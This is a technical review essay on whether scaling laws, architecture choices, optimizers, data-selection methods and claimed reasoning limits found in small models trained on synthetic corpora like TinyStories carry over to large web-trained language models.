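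Four passes isn't a fixed limit for TinyStories either. Cagnetta and colleagues made 8 to 20 passes over their data with most models, and tried up to 64 with Llama-style ones. They tuned the number of passes along with weight decay, which discourages memorization by keeping parameters small. Their standard model had 98 million parameters, compared with Nguyen's 1.4 billion, and they tried much stronger weight decay. The safe number of passes depends on the model and the training settings as well as the corpus.

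### Power laws without language

Eldan and Li saw a power law in their story-trained models and suggested that the phenomenon might be universal. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found power laws in models trained on data with almost no structure. They randomly linked about 8,000 points with about 50,000 connections. A program then moved from point to point, choosing each step at random from the available links. The sequence of points served as training text, with each point as a token. Such text has no grammar and almost no very common or very rare words, and the tokens before the current one don't help predict the next.

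The loss of two-layer transformers trained on these sequences still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. The transformers learned less efficiently from data than a simple table of counts, which would have a data exponent of 1. A power law on TinyStories is therefore unsurprising, and is very weak evidence that story-trained models learn in the same way as web-trained ones.

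Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified real language in stages. They generated text from a bigram model based on FineWeb-Edu and from small transformers trained on the same corpus, then trained new two-layer transformers on each kind of text.

| Training text | Estimated floor of the loss (nats) | Data exponent | Parameter exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a bigram model | 5.40 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
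| From a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| From a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| FineWeb-Edu itself | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The data exponent barely changes, while the parameter exponent is about twice as high for the simplest text as for real language. TinyStories doesn't belong in this table, because its stories are both simpler and more predictable than web text. The simplified texts in the table are less predictable than real language, because they have lost most of the useful context.

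Encouragingly, small models trained on web text in the same paper reproduced most of a disagreement between two well-known studies of large models. The studies disagreed about how to divide a growing computing budget between model size and data. OpenAI's 2020 study recommended mostly making the model larger, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended increasing model size and data about equally. Barkeshli and colleagues used two-layer transformers that read only 100 tokens at a time. When they left the embeddings out of the parameter count, the best model size grew as the 0.74th power of the computing budget and the best amount of data as the 0.39th power. When they included the embeddings, the two exponents were nearly equal.

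This is good evidence that some scaling results hold across a large change in size when the kind of text stays the same. It is also a reason for caution about models trained on stories. Embeddings can make up half of their parameters, so the relation Eldan and Li found between computing budget and best model size may depend on which parameters they counted.

### Predicting the loss on one corpus from another

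If two corpora have scaling laws of the same form, a formula might convert one into the other. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six corpora, including web text, mathematics and computer code. They paired models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different corpora, and found that

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

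Here L₀ and L₁ are the losses of the two models, each on its own kind of text, and E₀ and E₁ are the floors for those texts. If κ is 1, the scaling laws of the two corpora have the same exponents. From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, a corpus of code, κ is 1.10, K is 0.63, and the floors are 1.97 and 0.85. If the first model has a loss of 2.97 on FineWeb-Edu, it is 1 nat above the floor, so the second model should have a loss of 0.63 + 0.85 = 1.48 on code. If the first model's loss falls to 0.5 nats above its floor, the second's should fall by slightly more than half, from 0.63 to 0.29 nats above its own.

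The conversions predicted the losses of models trained with 20 times as much computation as any used in the fits. They also reduced the number of models needed. With a full scaling law for one corpus and only eight models trained on another, Brandfonbrener and colleagues could fit the losses on the second corpus almost as well as with all 88 models. These fits explained about 99% of the variation in loss, compared with between 45% and 98% for fits based on the eight models alone.

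In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a single model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another. They plotted these pairs of losses for more than 6,000 saved copies of models. Copies trained on the same corpus fell on nearly the same curve, whatever their size, context length or optimizer settings, and architecture mattered little. Changing the training corpus shifted the curve.

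A Llama model and a Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that corpus, but on the Pile the Llama model's loss was 3.89 and the Mamba model's was 4.02. When trained on the Pile instead, both had a loss of 2.75 on the Pile and 3.32 on FineWeb-Edu.

Increasing a model's size moves it along a curve set by its training data. If this extends to stories, making a story-trained model larger would improve it without bringing its balance of strengths closer to a web-trained model's. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found something similar with code. As models trained on text with little or no code got better at that text, their loss on code fell more slowly, toward a much higher floor than that of models trained on code. Stories probably prepare a model even less well for web text, but neither group tested a story corpus.

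### Do the constants belong to the corpus?

The form of a scaling law carries over from stories to the web, though its constants may be specific to the corpus. The shared form is not very informative, because even models trained on random walks produce it.

The second half is partly wrong. Loss floors do depend on the corpus, and in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' fits they range from 0.85 nats per token for code to 2.17 for web text. But the data exponents for their six corpora are all between 0.43 and 0.47, so halving the loss above the floor takes 4.4 to 5 times as much data on any of them. Barkeshli and colleagues' exponents of about 0.5 imply a similar figure.

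Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents give multiples of 42 and 137. Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the methods, since it seems unlikely that Wikipedia articles differ so much from web pages when code doesn't. Cagnetta and colleagues counted distinct tokens and repeated them many times, while the other two groups took their exponents from training without deliberate repetition.

The treatment of the floor is probably even more important. Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted straight lines to the total loss on logarithmic axes, without subtracting a floor. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this can make an exponent less than half as large as it should be. In a made-up example, the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 nats when the data grows 4.7-fold:

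- with a floor of 0, α = ln(2.0 / 1.5) ÷ ln 4.7 = 0.19
- with a floor of 1, α = ln(1.0 / 0.5) ÷ ln 4.7 = 0.45

The same two losses can therefore give an exponent close to either Cagnetta and colleagues' or Brandfonbrener and colleagues'. A floor might also explain why the fitted exponent for stories drops when the fit includes more of the curve, although limited context could cause the same drop.

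The theory could still hold after this correction, because leaving out the floor would lower γ and α together. But the figures of 42 and 137 would then describe the slopes of two curves over a limited range, rather than what it takes to halve the reducible loss. They are more useful for comparing the two corpora with each other than with anything else.

The training method can also change an exponent when the corpus stays the same. For two-layer models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Barkeshli and colleagues found a parameter exponent of about 0.35 with standard training and 0.5 with a different way of scaling initial weights and learning rates. They also changed the context length and batch size, so the cause isn't certain. The gap of about 0.15 is larger than the variation across Brandfonbrener and colleagues' six corpora, where parameter exponents ranged from 0.40 to 0.45.

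A direct test would apply the conversion formula to stories. Researchers would train eight or more small models on stories, pair them with models trained on FineWeb-Edu by the same method, and predict the losses of larger story-trained models. Across the six existing corpora, κ was between 0.88 and 1.13. A value in that range for stories would mean that stories and web text have similar exponents and differ mainly in their floors and multipliers, while a value well outside it would mean that stories scale differently.

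The original TinyStories is too small for this. At the smallest compute budget Brandfonbrener and colleagues used, a model with 20 million parameters would train on about 1.7 billion tokens, three and a half times the whole corpus. Researchers would have to generate more stories, because if they repeated the old ones, the exponents would also reflect the effect of repetition.

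## Do design choices tested on small synthetic corpora hold at scale?

Scaling laws describe how one design improves with size and data, but developers must also choose between designs before paying for a large training run. Small synthetic corpora could help them choose, since a ranking of designs can carry over even if the numbers don't. Results so far are mixed. One architectural change chosen on artificial tasks has held up in web-trained models with 8 billion parameters. Training on machine-written text has spread from TinyStories to some of the largest models, although the text is now very different. Researchers disagree about whether new optimizers keep their advantage in larger models, and a tokenizer that greatly improved story-trained models would probably be a poor choice for models trained on web text.

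### Five artificial tasks

In the most thorough attempt to choose an architecture on synthetic data, Allen-Zhu (2025, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1) compared architectures on five artificial tasks rather than on stories. Each task was meant to isolate one skill.

| Task | Skill | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Reasoning depth | Read the links of a ring in shuffled order, then name the item k steps after a given one |
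| Brevo | Reasoning breadth | List everything a given item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order |
| Capo | Knowledge capacity | Memorize invented biographies after seeing each one 100 times |
| Mano | Knowledge manipulation | Do nested arithmetic modulo 23 without writing down any steps |
| Lano | Structure | Write sequences that obey an ambiguous artificial grammar |

Outside the biography task, the models had 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768, which keeps them below 100 million parameters.

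Transformers turned out to be inefficient at something very simple. To recall what followed an earlier token, a model first has to pass information from each token to its neighbour, as in the first step of an induction head. A transformer can do this only with attention, which is built to search the whole text. Allen-Zhu therefore added Canon layers, which mix each token's list of numbers with those of the three tokens before it:

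h′(t) = h(t) + w₀ ⊙ h(t) + w₁ ⊙ h(t − 1) + w₂ ⊙ h(t − 2) + w₃ ⊙ h(t − 3)

Here h(t) is the list at position t, the w's are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each transformer layer has up to four places for such a mix, and using all of them adds less than 0.5% to a small model's parameter count.

On the artificial tasks, Canon layers increased reasoning depth two- to fourfold, breadth by about 30%, and knowledge capacity by 10% to 15%. On one version of Depo, the ordinary transformer was almost always wrong at four steps, while the one with Canon layers was right more than half the time at eight. The layers also helped when each link in the ring took up 10 to 14 tokens, more than the four that a Canon layer covers, so they do more than copy single tokens.

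### The same layers on web text

Allen-Zhu's first test on real text, which used models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, found no clear gain for ordinary transformers. Retraining the same model with a new seed moved some benchmark scores by up to 4 points, which would hide any modest improvement.

The follow-up, Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, used at least ten times as many tokens, drawn from Nemotron-CC, a filtered web corpus that language models have partly rewritten. The table gives scores without and with Canon layers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and the last column shows how much less text the Canon model needed to reach the ordinary model's final MMLU score.

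| Parameters and tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates. In every comparison, the worse of the two runs with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the better run without them. This is good evidence that the choice transferred across large gaps in model size and data. It is not conclusive, because the runs did not vary the seed, and the Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the comparison tests the two changes together. The size of the gain did not transfer in any simple sense. Canon layers doubled reasoning depth on the synthetic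 tasks and added one or two points on benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and common sense.

The difference appeared in models with under 100 million parameters but not in one with 1.3 billion, because the artificial tasks separate designs by wide margins, sometimes 90% against 5%, whereas web training at the larger scale separates them by less than the noise. A small corpus is therefore useful for comparing designs only if it is hard enough that their results differ. TinyStories may be too easy for this, since Eldan and Li's best eight-layer and twelve-layer models had the same loss on it.

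Some more detailed predictions also held. Linear models replace attention with a fixed-size memory and differ in how they update it. Gated linear attention, the simplest one tested, adds each new item to a fading memory, while Gated DeltaNet also corrects what is already there. On the artificial tasks, Canon layers made gated linear attention perform about as well as Gated DeltaNet. On web text, the benchmark averages of improved versions of the two differed by up to 1.1 points without Canon layers and by at most 0.3 points with them, across all three model sizes.

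The evidence for other findings is more mixed. For gated linear attention, the share of tokens that Canon layers saved fell from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion, so a design choice can still help at larger scale, but by less. The 2025 paper also concluded that adding Canon layers never hurts. But at 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba2, another linear model, scored 2 to 3 points lower on MMLU with them throughout the second half of training. The prediction that transformers learn multi-step retrieval faster than linear models remains untested on web text, because almost every model still did no better than chance.

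This approach is attractive mainly because it uses much less compute. One run on an artificial task takes 10 to 128 processor-hours, compared with about 40,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model on a somewhat faster chip.

### Ranking architectures on simplified text

Allen-Zhu's experiments change size and data together. Yang, Kindratenko and Zhai (2025), in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum*, held size fixed. They sampled 100 million tokens of web pages, books, conversations, code and other text, and had GPT-4 rewrite most of it in plain sentences, using mainly the 2,000 most common words, which produced a corpus of 71 million tokens. They trained four architectures with about 14 million parameters each on the natural-language part of either the original or the rewritten corpus, and fine-tuned them on a simplified form of GLUE. The scores below are averages over eight tasks, scaled so that the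 worst result on each task is 0 and the best is 1.

| Architecture | Simplified text | Original text | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| BERT | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Llama | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Mamba | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The four architectures rank in the same order on both kinds of text. There are 24 possible orders, so the match is unlikely to be luck. Ease of fine-tuning can't be the only explanation either, because the order is different without pretraining. Simplifying the language therefore doesn't seem to change a ranking much, at least while the range of topics stays broad, though stories would be a harder test.

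The ranking holds less well at larger model sizes. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison at 8 billion parameters in which Mamba models matched or beat transformers. In Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs, the ordinary Mamba2 model averaged 67.3 on the 13 benchmarks and the ordinary transformer averaged 66.9. Size may not be the only reason for the change, since the tests were different and Mamba2 is a newer design. Transformers were still much better at finding a fact stated earlier in the prompt, so which architecture is better at 8 billion parameters depends on the test.

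### Do faster optimizers stay faster?

An optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of the step for each parameter separately. Newer ones such as Muon and Soap treat a layer's whole table of weights as a unit. Researchers measure their advantage as

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs for a given loss ÷ tokens the new optimizer needs

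If Muon reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimizers on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Because the mixture stayed the same, the results isolate the effect of model size. The best speed-up over AdamW was 1.4 times at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times at 300 and 520 million, and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to these results predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

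Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models twice as fast as AdamW, but many had tuned the new optimizer carefully and AdamW badly. On a model with 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made AdamW itself up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe, which suggests that much of the claimed advantage did not exist even in small models.

Researchers disagree about whether the rest really shrinks. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found a speed-up of about 1.4 times at every model size they tested from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate to each layer's dimensions, using a different formula for each optimizer, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Without these adjustments, the speed-up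 quickly disappeared as the models grew.

Small errors in these settings matter because loss changes so slowly with computation. Qiu and colleagues note that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated computation. At that rate, a loss that is 1.2% too high would turn a 1.4-fold speed-up into a 1.1-fold one. Wen and colleagues tuned their smaller models thoroughly but extrapolated the settings for 1.2 billion parameters, and they checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. Poor settings for Muon could therefore explain part of the decline. Allen-Zhu's suggestion that benchmarks for larger models mostly measure skills a model can learn with any reasonable optimizer can't explain these results, because Wen and colleagues calculated the speed-ups from the loss.

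Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, was trained with a variant of Muon, so Muon is at least usable at scale. But this doesn't measure how much it speeds up training.

Story-trained models seem particularly poorly suited to comparing optimizers. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the best optimizer depended on the amount of text per parameter. Muon was best at one to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. One pass over TinyStories gives a model with 1 million parameters 24 times the usual amount, and a model with 33 million less than the usual amount. If the best optimizer differs between these models, the cause might therefore be the amount of text per parameter rather than model size. Batch size may also affect the ranking. Wen and colleagues think it largely explains why a rival study, which used much smaller batches,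 ranked the optimizers differently.

### Choosing training data with small runs

Small models are most often used to choose training data, and here there is a good estimate of how often they get it right. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on each of 25 corpora, with 100 tokens per parameter. They then took every pair of corpora and calculated

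decision accuracy = pairs where the small-run winner also wins at 1 billion parameters ÷ all pairs

Using models with 150 million parameters to choose the better corpus gave the right answer in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a run at 150 million parameters takes only about 2% as much compute as one at a billion.

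Much smaller runs can work too if researchers measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer to an exam question. A tiny model rarely picks that answer, but the probability still varies with the training text. Using such probabilities, Magnusson and colleagues predicted the better corpus more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks, including MMLU, with 0.01% of the computation. That is about enough computation to train a model with 10 million parameters, a typical size for a story-trained model. So a tiny model can be a useful guide to data if it trains on the text in question. But all 25 corpora consisted largely of web text, and the experiment doesn't show that results on stories would help anyone choose between them.

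How predictable the rankings of corpora are depends heavily on the benchmark. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with a hundred-thousandth of the target computation, while those on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, were hard to predict at any size. None of the eight methods Magnusson and colleagues tried for fitting scaling laws to several small sizes was more efficient than ranking the corpora at one size.

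A ranking can also mislead if the large model gets better treatment than the small ones. Engineers tune a large model's settings to the corpus they have chosen, but small trial runs typically share one set of settings. *DataDecide* doesn't address this problem, because its large models follow a fixed recipe as well. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) proposes training the small models with a very low learning rate. For a single plain training step with a small learning rate η,

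change in validation loss ≈ −η × (slope on the training text · slope on the validation text)

where the dot product of the two slopes is large if learning from one text also helps with the other. At a very low learning rate, the ranking therefore depends mainly on how similar each corpus is to the validation text, from the model's point of view. The paper reports that this ranking agrees better with the one for tuned large models. It also makes the choice of validation text crucial. If researchers validated on children's stories, a story corpus would win, however little it taught a model about anything else.

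### From TinyStories to rephrased web pages

TinyStories made the design choice to replace web text with text generated by a language model. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) traces how this approach was later used. Microsoft's phi models, which soon followed TinyStories, had fewer than 2 billion parameters and outperformed models up to ten times larger. They were already trained on a mixture of synthetic and web text. Cosmopedia, an open corpus, then applied the approach to textbooks and blog posts as well as stories, using prompts drawn from web pages.

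Writing a whole synthetic corpus from scratch is expensive, and the text has the gaps and errors of the model that wrote it. The WRAP method therefore had a smaller language model rephrase existing web pages, for instance as questions and answers. Nvidia did the same on a much larger scale for Nemotron-CC, whose best synthetic part has 1.5 trillion tokens. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, built BeyondWeb, which rephrases selected web pages in many styles.

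DatologyAI compared these corpora by training models on each. The three rival synthetic corpora made up 40% of the training text, and RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, made up the rest. The scores are average accuracies on 14 benchmarks.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| With Cosmopedia (written from scratch) | 52.2 | 55.8 |
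| With WRAP (rephrased as questions and answers) | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| With Nemotron-CC's best synthetic part | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb scored 63.7, 7.1 points higher than one trained on RedPajama alone. The lead was 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 7.3 at 3 billion, so the benefit doesn't appear to shrink with model size. The comparison comes from the company that makes BeyondWeb, and BeyondWeb started from better web pages than WRAP did. But Allen-Zhu cites similar results from Nvidia. After a trillion training tokens, Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks with Nemotron-CC and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu.

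WRAP, which rephrases web pages, and Cosmopedia, which is written from scratch, score about the same, so rephrasing isn't inherently better. But it is easier to scale because there are always more web pages to rephrase, whereas Cosmopedia has about 27 billion tokens and would have to be repeated about 15 times to fill 40% of a trillion-token run. Variety seems to matter more, since DatologyAI found that synthetic text keeps helping over trillions of tokens only if it is rephrased in a range of styles. Having a model continue web pages was little better than repeating the originals.

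Later synthetic corpora still rely on the principle from TinyStories that a language model can write useful training text if its prompts are carefully controlled. Their text is less simple, because they are designed to pack more information into each token. DatologyAI found that simple summaries of web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the density of information rather than the knowledge of the model that wrote the text.

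Another small synthetic experiment anticipated the use of rephrasing. According to Allen-Zhu, an earlier part of the series found that a model trained on 100 identical copies of an invented biography often couldn't answer questions about it, but could when the same facts appeared in varied wording. As with Canon layers, a simple corpus isolated a problem that also exists in web text, where many facts appear in only a few wordings.

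### A tokenizer made for stories

The tokenizer is the clearest example of a design choice that may not transfer to other corpora. Finke and colleagues replaced GPT-2's 50,257-entry tokenizer with a 4,096-entry one built from SimpleStories and common English prefixes and suffixes. With the architecture unchanged, coherence rose by 26.7 points out of 100 and overall quality by 27.5. The model also shrank from 65 million parameters to 35 million, because a smaller vocabulary needs fewer embeddings. Of the choices in this section, this one had the largest effect on the writing quality of a story-trained model.

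Simple stories use little of GPT-2's vocabulary, so cutting it to 4,096 entries removed mostly unused tokens. In web text, those tokens represent names, technical terms and pieces of code. A 4,096-entry tokenizer would split such words into many fragments, so each document would take more compute to process and less of it would fit in the context.

The right vocabulary size depends on the size of the model as well as the data. Embeddings make up a much smaller share of the parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model than in a story-trained one, even with a far larger vocabulary. Allen-Zhu used 32,000 entries for the models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters and 128,256 for those with 8 billion. Using the larger vocabulary in the 1.3-billion-parameter models would have added about 394 million parameters. The lesson that the vocabulary should suit the corpus and the model probably transfers,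 but the specific size of 4,096 entries doesn't.

### Why some choices held

Canon layers mix neighbouring tokens, an operation that almost any text requires and that transformers otherwise perform inefficiently. If this is why they help, designs that already mix neighbouring tokens should benefit less. On web text, Allen-Zhu found that transformers and gated linear attention gained most, Gated DeltaNet about half as much, and Mamba2 least. This pattern is better evidence of transfer than the average gain, because it suggests that the layers help for the same reason on synthetic data and web text.

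A small tokenizer also helps story-trained models for clear reasons: their texts use few different words, and embeddings take up a large share of their parameters. Neither is true of a large web-trained model. The best optimizer settings change with model size, so researchers have to compare optimizers again at each size or use a tested rule to adjust the settings. Before trusting a result from a small model, they can therefore ask what the improvement depends on and whether that will also be true of the large model.

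These few cases are probably not representative. Researchers are more likely to use 40,000 processor-hours on an idea that looked good in small models than on one that didn't, so designs that would do poorly in models trained on stories but well in models trained on web text mostly go unnoticed. A fairer test would start from design choices whose value in large web-trained models is already known, and count how often the better choices also do better in story-trained models. At least one such result exists. Finke and colleagues rebuilt the largest original TinyStories model with the Llama architecture, which became popular through web-trained models, and its stories became more original and more coherent.

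## Can small synthetic experiments predict the limits of large models?

Researchers also use small models on artificial data to argue about what large models can't do or what will go wrong with them. Such experiments have a poor record of predicting what large models can't do, but a better one of showing what is possible.

A single transformer that succeeds at a task is enough to prove that transformers can do it. A small model's failure can't prove that the task is impossible for transformers, because that claim covers every size, training corpus and training method. The failure can still refute the claim that the transformer architecture guarantees success on new combinations of familiar steps. To infer a limit on large models from it, researchers need a further premise, such as a theorem that covers both small and large models or a trend that holds as size and data grow.

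### Chain-of-thought reasoning on letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models from scratch on puzzles that each give a string of letters and two operations to apply in order. Each operation is either "rotate", which replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, or "shift", which moves the first letter to the end. For HUSP with two rotations, the model should write the intermediate string UHFC and then the answer, HUSP.

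The models were right 100% of the time on the kinds of puzzle they had trained on, but they almost never got the whole chain right on new combinations of the same two operations.

| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
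| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the models got the right answer from the wrong step, because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on every three-letter and five-letter string. Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and that its success depends on how far the test is from the training data rather than on architecture or scale. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* presented the experiment as evidence about language models in general.

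The puzzles are a weaker test than the scores suggest. In the first row, every training puzzle that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so a model could learn "after a shift, always rotate" and never make a mistake in training. The score of 0.01% fits this explanation. A model that always rotated would be right only when rotating and shifting give the same result. For four-letter strings, this happens only with patterns like ANAN, which account for 26 of the 456,976 possible strings, or 0.006%.

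The models had to read the second instruction after a rotation, so they could have learned the more general rule that any operation can follow any other. But they had only three kinds of puzzle to learn it from, while web text contains far more combinations of instructions.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a theorem, which might seem to supply the missing premise:

expected test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × (distance between training and test data) + a small sampling term

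Here B is the largest possible loss, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, it can guarantee success when the distance is small but can't show that a model will fail when the distance is large. For a kind of puzzle that never occurs in training, the distance is 1 and the limit is roughly 2B, which adds no information because the loss can't exceed B anyway.

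### The objections, and the authors' reply

*Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, objects that the model had only about 600,000 parameters, and that reasoning seems to require much larger models. Goedecke also argues that the puzzles involve computation, not reasoning, because the model follows a fixed procedure and never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. Real reasoning models do both in ordinary language, with words such as "wait". Finally, he objects that the paper doesn't compare its models with people, who also reason badly outside their own field.

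In the current version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues partly answer the first objection by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and finding the same pattern throughout. The largest models still learned from the same letter strings as the smallest, so the experiments address the difference in model size but not in training data.

To address the data gap, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two web-trained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Both got every familiar puzzle right. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama was right 8.5% of the time and Qwen 0.01%. This is better evidence, though fine-tuning on a few kinds of puzzle may teach a model to do only those. A fairer test would be to explain both operations in plain English to a model that hasn't been fine-tuned.

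The small models quickly overcame this failure when examples of the new kind made up about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely on similar training examples. The result also suggests that a broad corpus could prevent many such failures by happening to include similar examples. The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles may miss much of the richness of natural language, and that they can't measure the distance between training and test data for commercial models because developers don't disclose the training data.

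### Lines, sine waves and their sums

An earlier experiment raises the same problem using numbers instead of text. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters. Each training sequence listed some inputs x with their outputs f(x), and the model had to predict the output for the next input. In one version, half of the functions were straight lines and half were sine waves.

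The model learned to recognize which kind of function it was seeing. Given a few points from a line it predicted a line, and given points from a sine wave it predicted a sine wave. In a similar test with two kinds of linear function, a model trained on both did about as well on each as a specialist. Yadlowsky and colleagues then tested the first model on weighted sums:

f(x) = w × line(x) + (1 − w) × sine(x)

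The predictions were reasonable when w was close to 0 or 1, but erratic when both parts contributed substantially. The model also handled sine waves of fairly unusual frequencies, but not extreme ones. Yadlowsky and colleagues suggested that large models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt may come more from the coverage of their training data than from a general ability to extrapolate.

Yadlowsky and colleagues left open whether the result applies to models that read tokens or natural language. They tried to train a version that divided the numbers into tokens, but could not reduce its loss much.

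The model's failure on sums also may not reflect a limit at all. Every training sequence was a pure line or a pure sine wave, so the model's predictions for sums had no effect on its training loss. Even a perfect statistician who knew that each sequence was one or the other would have had no reason to expect a sum. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer doesn't automatically learn to add functions it knows separately, but it might still learn to do so from data that includes some sums. The failures of story-trained models on unfamiliar openings are ambiguous in the same way.

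### What frontier models did in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), it was a general-purpose reasoning model and solved the problem in one shot. Some AI systems for mathematics rely on separate software to check their proofs, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that this proof came from the model's own chain of thought.

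This result is consistent with everything Zhao and colleagues measured, since a transformer trained on three kinds of letter puzzle can still fail on the fourth. But it refutes the claim that chain-of-thought reasoning also breaks down under even moderate changes from the training data in models with far broader training. The training data can't have contained the disproof of an open conjecture. Even if every step was familiar, the model had to combine the steps in a new way, which is what the small models failed to do.

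A defender could reply that the proof was close to the training data in some less obvious sense, but nobody can measure that distance for OpenAI's model. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, thinks reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He may be right about the mechanism, but if every success counts as evidence that the problem was close to the training data, no result could refute the claim.

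A single proof shows that a model can reason its way to a new result, but not how often the model fails on problems of similar difficulty or whether the written steps describe what it does. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones without hurting a model's performance on a formal task. In another study, of large open models, 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. These findings independently support one part of the "mirage" argument, that right answers can come with the wrong steps. The third row of the table shows a case of this from the letter puzzles.

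The frontier results are less of a problem for Yadlowsky and colleagues. They mainly suggested that broad coverage matters, and frontier models have had far broader training than a mixture of lines and sine waves. The unit distance result conflicts only with a stronger reading of their work, that transformers can never go usefully beyond their training examples.

### Does training on generated text ruin a model?

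One prediction is that large models will get worse as more of the web text they train on comes from earlier models. Researchers who simulated this found that each generation was worse than the last, an effect they named model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues first demonstrated it in OPT-125m, a small web-trained model, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025).

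Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most such simulations threw away the old data at each generation. They compared this with keeping it, using TinyStories and models of 9 to 125 million parameters:

1. Train a model on TinyStories for one pass.
2. Have it generate a new corpus of the same size.
3. Either replace the old data with the new corpus, or add the new corpus to the old data.
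4. Train a new model from scratch on the result, and repeat.

Replacing the data raised the loss on real TinyStories text with every generation. By the eighth, a 125-million-parameter model's output included the phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". Accumulating the data instead kept the loss level or lowered it, at every model size and both sampling temperatures tested.

Accumulating data also increases the amount of training text, so the researchers tested whether quantity alone explained the difference. They replaced the old data but let the synthetic corpus grow as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, but more slowly. Keeping the original stories therefore helped by more than adding text, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

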